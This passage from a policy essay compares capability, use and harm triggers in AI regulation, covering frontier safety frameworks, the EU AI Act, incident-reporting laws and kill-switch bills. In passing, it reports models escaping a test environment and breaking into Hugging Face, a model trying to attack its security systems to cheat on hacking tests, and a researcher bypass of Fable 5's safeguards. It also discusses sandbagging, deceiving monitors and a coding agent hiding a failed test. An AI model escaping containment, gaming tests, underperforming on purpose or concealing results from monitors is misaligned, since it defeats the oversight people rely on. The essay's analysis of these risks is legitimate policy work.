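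Mowshowitz doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic tried to deal with this in an earlier version of its policy by requiring a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model trained with about six times as much effective compute became dangerous. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its 2024 tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin, and that nobody could yet predict it with confidence. It saw little risk at the time because abilities were improving smoothly as models grew, but that reasoning would not hold for a sudden jump.

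### Astra and the critical cyber threshold

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its framework's Critical level for cyberattack. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. Axios broke the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reporting that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until suitable safeguards were in place.

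OpenAI therefore acted while still in doubt. Its formal judgement that the model met the threshold came 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra beat OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a wide margin on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took over the underlying computer, and it found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control.

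Those results, though impressive, don't by themselves settle whether the model met the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described successful attacks on a browser and an operating system, so somebody had to decide whether that was enough. OpenAI made the cautious choice, which took time and money, so there is little reason to think the judgement was self-serving.

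OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both Astra's test results and a July break-in as reasons for slowing down, though news reports made the resulting pause sound simpler. In the break-in, two other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the break-in. The threshold led OpenAI to monitor every use of Astra with tools and to stop internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Some Astra training met these rules and continued. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. It estimated that monitoring increased the compute needed for the monitored activity by about 20 percent.

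The framework's rule for a Critical model is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Whether a partial pause satisfied that rule is open to dispute. The larger weakness is that OpenAI had not written the standard. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI was still planning the revision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, had already pointed out that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The trigger worked, but OpenAI then had to decide within weeks what the trigger required.

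OpenAI judged on 1 September that its safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have had to stop the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

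### What tests miss

A test measures only what a model did under that test's conditions. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after release. Anthropic noted in its log of changes that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model tries many times and the tester keeps the best attempt. Anthropic thought the omission had probably made little difference.

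Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. If a model solves a task 10 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. One success is enough for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, but a tester who made a single attempt would most likely record a failure.

Tests overstate capability when a model has seen the answers in training, which is why OpenAI replaced ExploitBench with newer flaws. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and its framework tells staff to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume the worst plausible score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses the same problem in its assessment of weapons risk.

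Even an accurate high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model would help anyone in practice. By 2025, AI models did well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment on whether that translated into laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together imitated the main steps of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers had fixed their analysis plan in advance.

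The AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced success or greatly increased it.

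The trial is good evidence that a model's high score on a written test can overstate how much it helps a beginner in the lab. It is weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested mid-2025 models, which are more than a year older than Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and it did not measure the effect on experts, who matter most for the higher thresholds. Trials of this kind take months to run and write up, and developers had already replaced the tested models when this one appeared in February 2026.

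Developers therefore have to rely on quicker tests and judgement. Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. According to the 2025 critique of OpenAI, the company's framework includes almost nothing about the tests. Outsiders can read the threshold but don't know what score would count as crossing it.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a capability threshold alone can also miss how people will use a system after release. The same model may be fairly safe when access is monitored but dangerous once anyone can download it.

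### How the law uses capability

Under California's SB 53, each company that must publish a safety framework sets its own capability thresholds and must follow the framework it publishes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, lists the kinds of catastrophic risk the framework must address, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, serious autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade human control. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of such a kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

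A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe in California but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI handles the difference with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it covers OpenAI's legal duties and depends on the compute thresholds in the law. Anthropic likewise covers statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. So the well-known voluntary frameworks are not necessarily the ones a state would enforce.

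Under this arrangement, legislators do not have to predict which abilities will become dangerous, and a company can add a threshold without waiting for a new statute. However, two companies under the same law can set different thresholds for the same danger, or one of them can set none.

The European Union keeps more of the decision for itself. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the 10²⁵ threshold is only a proxy for these. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, but also the model's size, training data and number of users in Europe. The Commission therefore judges capability and reach together, and could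 take account of a model like R1 that a compute threshold alone would not cover.

Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI was urging Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". The rules would include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting for the most advanced systems. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, but changed its position after the break-in at Hugging Face and the results from Astra.

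The term "capability-based" doesn't specify who measures capability. If developers do, a national law would resemble SB 53 with heavier duties. Measurement by outsiders would require enough competent evaluators. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. OpenAI supported both bills.

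A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals, and might also be necessary. He is probably right about both, but the cost to start-ups depends on whether the rules exempt companies below a certain size, as it does with the compute thresholds Sacks complained about.

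OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The training run itself would trigger the duty, so nobody would need to wait for a test result. This addresses a problem with capability triggers, because a model can do damage inside the company before anyone has finished measuring its capabilities.

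### Defining the frontier by relative performance

A law can also decide whom it covers by comparing each model's capabilities with those of the best models. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, sets its cutoff a year behind the best models. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative, covering those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The benchmark clause that legislators cut from SB 1047 instead set a fixed standard, which more and more models would have met over time.

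A relative definition needs no updating, and it would have covered R1 because R1 followed o1 so closely. But a model's rank is a poor guide to its danger. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon would stop counting as frontier once it fell more than a year behind the best models, though it would help the novice as much as before. A new model at the top of the rankings would count even if it were harmless. A highly specialised biology model may never count, because the definition covers only general-purpose systems.

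For this reason, relative performance makes more sense for choosing which developers outsiders should examine than for choosing safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it in roughly this way, proposing a basic level of independent audit for frontier AI generally and a stricter one for the companies closest to the state of the art. New releases and serious incidents would prompt fresh reviews, and an audit's conclusions would lapse once its main assumptions stopped being true. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

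Someone would still have to measure the gap. Different benchmarks put different models ahead, and a gap in performance can't be converted precisely into months. The strongest model may also be one that outsiders have never seen. In early August 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model, Astra, that had shown a large advance in coding and hacking in the company's tests. A regulator who compared only public models would have underestimated the frontier and might have covered developers who were more than a year behind it.

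## Triggers based on use

A law can base obligations on what AI is used for and on whom, so that regulators don't have to measure the model. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to most AI. Its compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models, while its rules for AI systems, the finished tools that may contain such a model, depend mainly on purpose. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with only transparency duties, and everything else.

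### Purpose, provider and deployer

The Act sorts systems by their "intended purpose". The current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The way a provider describes its product therefore strongly influences the product's tier, and the provider may be tempted to disclaim a purpose that would bring stricter obligations.

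A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer is any person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool for its doctors is a deployer. If it builds the tool itself, it is both provider and deployer. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash is neither a provider nor a deployer.

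Most of the outright bans depend on purpose and setting. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and using a person's profile alone to predict whether they will commit a crime.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which the law firm Gowling WLG summarises as covering areas such as employment, education, biometrics and access to services.

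The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee and stop the system. The system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend its use if the deployer finds that the system may be dangerous. The EU has postponed these duties. The delay is 16 months for the Annex III list, according to an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

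The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but sets no numerical limit. Levy and Perl contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation.

### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a small software firm trains a modest model on a retailer's past hiring decisions and sells the retailer a tool that scores and ranks job applicants. The tool is an AI system because it infers from its input how to produce a recommendation. A filter that follows a human-written rule to reject every CV without a driving licence is probably not an AI system. None of the bans covers the tool, though a feature that read applicants' emotions from video interviews would probably break one. The tool is on the Annex III list because its purpose falls under employment.

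The firm might then claim the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs into a common layout could qualify, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Under EU data-protection law, profiling includes using personal data to predict performance at work, so the ranking tool could not qualify. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change the system's purpose, so it doesn't matter that a recruiter makes the final choice.

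A firm that considers its tool exempt must document its reasons and register the tool before selling it, but it does not need outside approval first. Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who object that providers largely certify themselves and that industry lobbying produced broad exemptions.

As provider, the firm must examine the hiring data for bias. If the retailer has mostly promoted men, a model trained on its decisions may learn to favour them. As deployer, the retailer needs a trained person with the authority to overrule the ranking, and must keep the logs for at least six months. If the retailer also uses the system to rank staff who apply for promotion, it must tell them and their representatives first.

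If the retailer buys nothing and a manager instead pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten, the rejected applicants may be no better off. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the retailer may now have to do the risk assessment, bias checks and documentation. It is arguable whether typing a request changes the chatbot's intended purpose, and the manager is unlikely to have considered the question.

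### Chatbots and children

American states have written use triggers too. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). From 1 January the state attorney general can sue developers, and the penalties could include shutting a chatbot down. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the list covers simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided the day before, as well as the promotion of suicide. The trigger is a kind of conversation with a minor, regardless of the model's size.

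Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion bot laws in September. All twelve laws cover systems that hold continuing conversations with users, but differ over which products count. Brinsa argues that New York's new definition can reach general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as companions.

To obey a rule about children, a company has to know which users are children. New York requires several methods of checking age, at least one of which must work without government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a California law Newsom signed in September requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Use triggers can therefore reduce users' privacy,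 while a compute threshold does not.

### The case for regulating uses

The argument for triggers based on use is that harm depends on context. A chatbot that gets a film's release date wrong does little harm, but a similar error in a benefits office could cost a family its income. It seems sensible to put the heavier duties on the benefits office, and Newsom complained that SB 1047 did not make this distinction.

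The best objection to triggers based on use is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose and therefore no single context. Sorting by intended purpose works well for the CV tool, but a chatbot's maker may advertise it for nearly everything. The EU met this problem with image generators, many of which can produce a fake nude picture of a real person, though few providers would call that their purpose. The EU added a ban on such systems and a parallel one for child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for both.

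The recitals of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), state that the bans cover providers if their system's purpose is to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly make it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The second condition depends on the system's design, training and capabilities, so it is partly a capability trigger. Deployers still break the ban only if they use a system for the forbidden purpose. Legislators therefore had to combine use with capability to cover general-purpose tools.

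The next premise is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that writes reminders for a dentist can also write a fraudster's messages. If the premise holds, the duty belongs with whoever chooses the setting. But that person usually cannot repair the model, and the developer who can repair it does not see every setting. In the second version of the example, the retailer cannot inspect the chatbot's training data, and the developer may never learn that anyone is ranking applicants with the chatbot.

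The Act tries to connect the two. Deployers must tell providers what they learn, and a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will give. That can work between firms with a contract, but it does little for a model that anyone can download. This objection does not refute the premise, but it means that duties on users cannot replace duties on developers.

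Supporters of use triggers also rely on the expertise of existing regulators. A banking supervisor, for example, already understands what a bad lending decision does to a borrower and a bank. The EU moved further in this direction in 2026. The Commission may now limit the AI Act's high-risk requirements where product law protects people equally well, and machinery has moved to a sectoral approach, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes. Relying on sector regulators seems sound for banks and machines, but it fails for dangers that arise before any customer uses the model, because no sector is involved yet. For example, the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were not serving any customer.

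### Use inside the developer's own company

Internal deployment means that a developer puts a working system into use only within its own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that this can be riskier than a public release because staff often use versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer could do. The internal model may also be more capable than the public one. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public.

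At first sight such a system has no deployer and no listed purpose. Whether a law reaches it depends on a few words.

| Law | Wording that bears on internal use | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union" | Exempts research, testing and development before that point, and systems built solely for scientific research |
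| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", and review this before they "use it extensively internally" | Neither law defines "extensively", and public transparency reports come due only when a third party gets the model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill, 2025) | Covers developers of advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" | Its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to release "outside the custody of the developer" |

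*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, suggested that the words "put into effect" in Texas's AI legislation could also cover internal use.

Pistillo argues from the EU Act's definitions that it can cover internal use. A developer that gives a coding agent to its staff in Paris supplies the agent for its own use in the Union, and by using it becomes a deployer as well as a provider. Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital excludes models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its coding agent fits this exclusion, but the argument is weaker if the agent helps to build the next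 product.

The exemption for scientific research is also unclear. Pistillo reads it narrowly, borrowing from the EU's law on chemicals, which distinguishes product development from scientific work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, the Act would not cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave in a known way and then study, but it would cover a model that improves the company's training methods. Pistillo still treats the Act's application to internal use as an open question.

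Even if Pistillo is right, the Act's use triggers would add little. Research on AI is not a listed high-risk purpose, so few of the duties described above would apply to an internal research agent. The heavier duties would come from the rules on systemic risk, which depend on the 10²⁵ threshold or on the Commission's designation. The American state laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act similarly cover internal use only at developers above their compute and revenue thresholds, so a laboratory without revenue would be exempt from both the internal-use assessments and the safety framework.

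Testing is even harder to cover. The EU exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes a model that has broken out of the laboratory.

Internal use may also have no clear beginning. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to more tools. By March it may be far more capable, yet the company might not have to disclose anything if it judged each change to be minor. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require confidential summaries of internal-use risks every quarter, but not the underlying test data. Regulators have little to check the summaries against, because an internal system has no customers who might complain and no outside researchers studying it.

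### What only a use trigger takes into account

When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must weigh whether affected people can opt out, how much weaker their position is than the deployer's, how easily anyone can reverse the outcome, and whether a person could overrule the system. Counting training operations or testing the model in a laboratory would not reveal any of this. A CV-screening tool would fall far below every compute threshold and score nothing on a test of hacking or biology, but it could keep someone out of work in a town with one large employer.

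A use trigger can also put a duty on the organisation that knows how the system is used after the sale. The software firm can test its ranking for bias, but only the retailer knows whether its recruiters ever overrule it.

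## Triggers based on harm

An obligation can also begin when AI has hurt somebody or is about to. The oldest such trigger is the ordinary duty to pay for damage one has caused, which applies to makers of CV-screening tools and frontier laboratories alike. Frontier AI laws use harm mainly to decide when a developer must report an incident. Several bills in Congress would also use it to decide when the government may stop a model.

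### What California counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the term in four alternative clauses.

The first category covers cases where someone steals a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or accesses or alters them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. Suppose spies copy a model's weights in March and first use the copy in November, when they disable a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The developer owes California no report until November, and then only if it learns that its own model was involved.

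Loss of control over a model counts on the same condition. One injury is enough, and it need not be serious, but property damage doesn't count. If a model escaped its developer's control and wiped $800 million worth of records without injuring anyone, the incident would not qualify under this part of the test.

Another category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The definition requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion "with no meaningful human oversight". The oversight condition leaves a large gap. If a gang directs a model throughout an attack on a payment network, the attack may not qualify even if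 it does $3 billion of damage, because the gang supplies the human oversight.

It is also unclear how much harm must have happened. If a model helps someone release a pathogen and doctors contain the outbreak after 20 deaths, the developer could say that no catastrophe materialized. The state could answer that the release had always risked more than 50 deaths, and that the 20 deaths resulted from that risk.

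Only the limb on deception requires no victim. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour, because otherwise the developers who tested most for deception would have the most incidents to report. But a test of something else, such as hacking skill, is arguably not designed to elicit deception, so a model that fooled its monitors during one might still be reportable. The developer also has to judge whether the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe. For example, a coding agent that hides a failed test from its monitor is being deceptive, but few engineers would say this raises the risk of an event that kills 50 people.

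The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary every year.

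A death caused by a model below the compute threshold triggers nothing under SB 53, which merely encourages developers to report such incidents.

### Definitions that need no victim

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also generally require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Both set a 72-hour deadline and fine repeat violations up to $3 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

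The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, dropped the requirement of harm, so the developer in the spy example would have had to report the theft in March. But it also left out the provision on deception, so developers would not have had to report a model on the ground that it systematically misled its monitors. The draft kept California's 15-day reporting deadline.

Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, restored the deception limb when its sponsors introduced it in July. Under the current U.S. House text, developers must report unauthorized access to weights and loss of control even if no injury results. The definition of catastrophic risk now also includes non-public help with a "cyber weapon", which would probably cover the gang. The reporting deadline fell to 72 hours, counted from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.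 In California, a developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it finishes its investigation.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, reads the bill's loss-of-control provision as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The commentary welcomes this because networks always leak, and a developer tired of filing reports might have to build models that don't try to escape. It also warns that the developer could instead end up with models that try to escape only when nobody is watching, and that reports would fall in either case. The bill doesn't define loss of control, and the institute wants its sponsors to add a definition.

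The AI Incident Reporting Act, another bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, would give companies seven days to report an incident and would count attempts to evade human oversight as incidents, according to PYMNTS.

The EU's definition is wider than California's in a different way. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death qualifies, and in principle so does unlawful discrimination, which no American frontier law includes. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines that vary with the harm.

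The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, which the Act's definition does not mention. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, though they are the most authoritative interpretation of the Act until a court rules. It finds the case for including breaches convincing, because reporting is meant to tell regulators about systemic risks that only the developer can see.

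| Rule | Does it need actual harm? | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes, except for deception | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, SB 315 (enacted) | Generally yes | 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | No, but deception is left out | 15 days; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Only for the catastrophe limb | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
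| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Only for one of four limbs | 15 days from becoming aware |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Yes, except for security breaches | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

### Stopping a model

An incident report doesn't stop a model by itself. When the American government wanted to stop one quickly in June 2026, it had to improvise. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

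Moran and Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites both episodes and calls the use of export law awkward. The bill would require companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and only if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them and offers them to others, so a laboratory that kept its model to itself would be exempt.

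In the press release, Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, describes a power to act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), however, a credible risk is not enough, because the Secretary may issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". But the incident need not have harmed anyone. It could be at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct, or it could be interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that nobody intended.

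Read literally, the bill's concealment provision would cover the coding agent that hid a failed test, because it does not require any increase in catastrophic risk. The bill relies on the Secretary to keep the response proportionate. Like SB 53, it excludes behaviour during testing, but its exclusion is broader because it covers any structured test, whatever its purpose. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and could challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but neither step would automatically suspend the order. Ignoring the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

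The FRONTIER Act would let the government act earlier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. This provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The department would have to show adequate evidence at a hearing. A final order would then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Courts could overturn a final order on ordinary administrative grounds, such as arbitrariness. They could not intervene against a provisional order until a final order had replaced it, except on constitutional claims.

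Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, only a federal court could block a model, after hearing the Commerce Department's case for doing so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk they found.

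Safety advocates criticised the draft within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. Other critics pointed out that the evaluators would not need a licence, so they could compete to offer the least demanding checks.

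When the draft leaked, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that it represented the framework the company had promoted since June and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. That framework asked Congress for authority to block or delay dangerous deployments, as Quartz (2026) reported at the time. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

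Calvin's point about the balancing may be weaker than it looks, because a court that has already found an imminent risk of 50 deaths knows the harm of inaction. The objection about speed is harder to answer. The June export controls took effect without a judge, and the draft would prevent that from happening again. Anthropic had reason to want this, since it had just lost two models for days or weeks to a rule written for another purpose. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. A provisional order followed by a quick hearing, as in the FRONTIER Act, would seem to address both concerns better than June's improvised controls or a trial beforehand.

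All of these powers except the Kill Switch Act's depend on a forecast. To show that a catastrophe is imminent before anyone is hurt, officials would need evidence of what the model can do and what it is about to do, and most of that evidence would come from the same tests and judgements that capability triggers rely on. Requiring the catastrophe to be imminent raises the standard of proof, but officials still have to predict it.

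### Before the harm or after it

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard economic analysis of the choice between preventing harm by rule and making those who cause it pay. Under liability, the prospect of paying damages makes a firm careful, and the state need not act until somebody sues. Safety regulation requires the firm to take set precautions whether or not anything goes wrong.

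Shavell compares liability with regulation on four considerations, two of which favour liability. Firms often know more than regulators about the risks and benefits of what they do, so they are better placed to choose precautions. Liability is also cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with cases in which harm occurs. The other two considerations favour regulation. A firm may not have enough money to pay for the harm it could do, and it may escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody can prove who caused the harm. In both situations, the threat of damages is too small to make the firm careful enough.

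Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, to society. A firm with $100 billion to lose would go bankrupt and pay no more than that, so the precaution is worth only 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year, to the firm. If the precaution costs $300 million a year, the benefit to society exceeds the cost, but a firm looking only at its own losses won't buy it. If the victims also have only an even chance of tracing the disaster to the firm and winning in court, the precaution's value to the firm falls to $50 million a year.

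Liability gives firms even less reason to take precautions that limit the damage. Suppose the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 percent, and a better shutdown system would cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion without changing that chance. The system would save society $5 billion a year on average, but it would save the firm nothing, because the firm would lose its $100 billion either way.

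Smaller harms don't raise this problem. If the same firm risks a $2 billion accident, cutting the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $2 million a year to both society and the firm, as long as the victims can sue. Compulsory insurance could extend this to somewhat larger harms, but an insurer would have to be able to pay the $1 trillion itself.

Shavell concluded that society should generally use both liability and safety regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, published the same year, he added that a regulator that cannot tell which firms are riskiest should demand less than it would without liability, and let the fear of lawsuits push the riskier firms to take more care. California's mix of light duties in advance and ordinary lawsuits afterwards roughly fits this advice. But the advice assumes that firms respond to the fear of lawsuits,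 which has little effect when the potential harm is a trillion-dollar disaster.

### The case for waiting, and its limits

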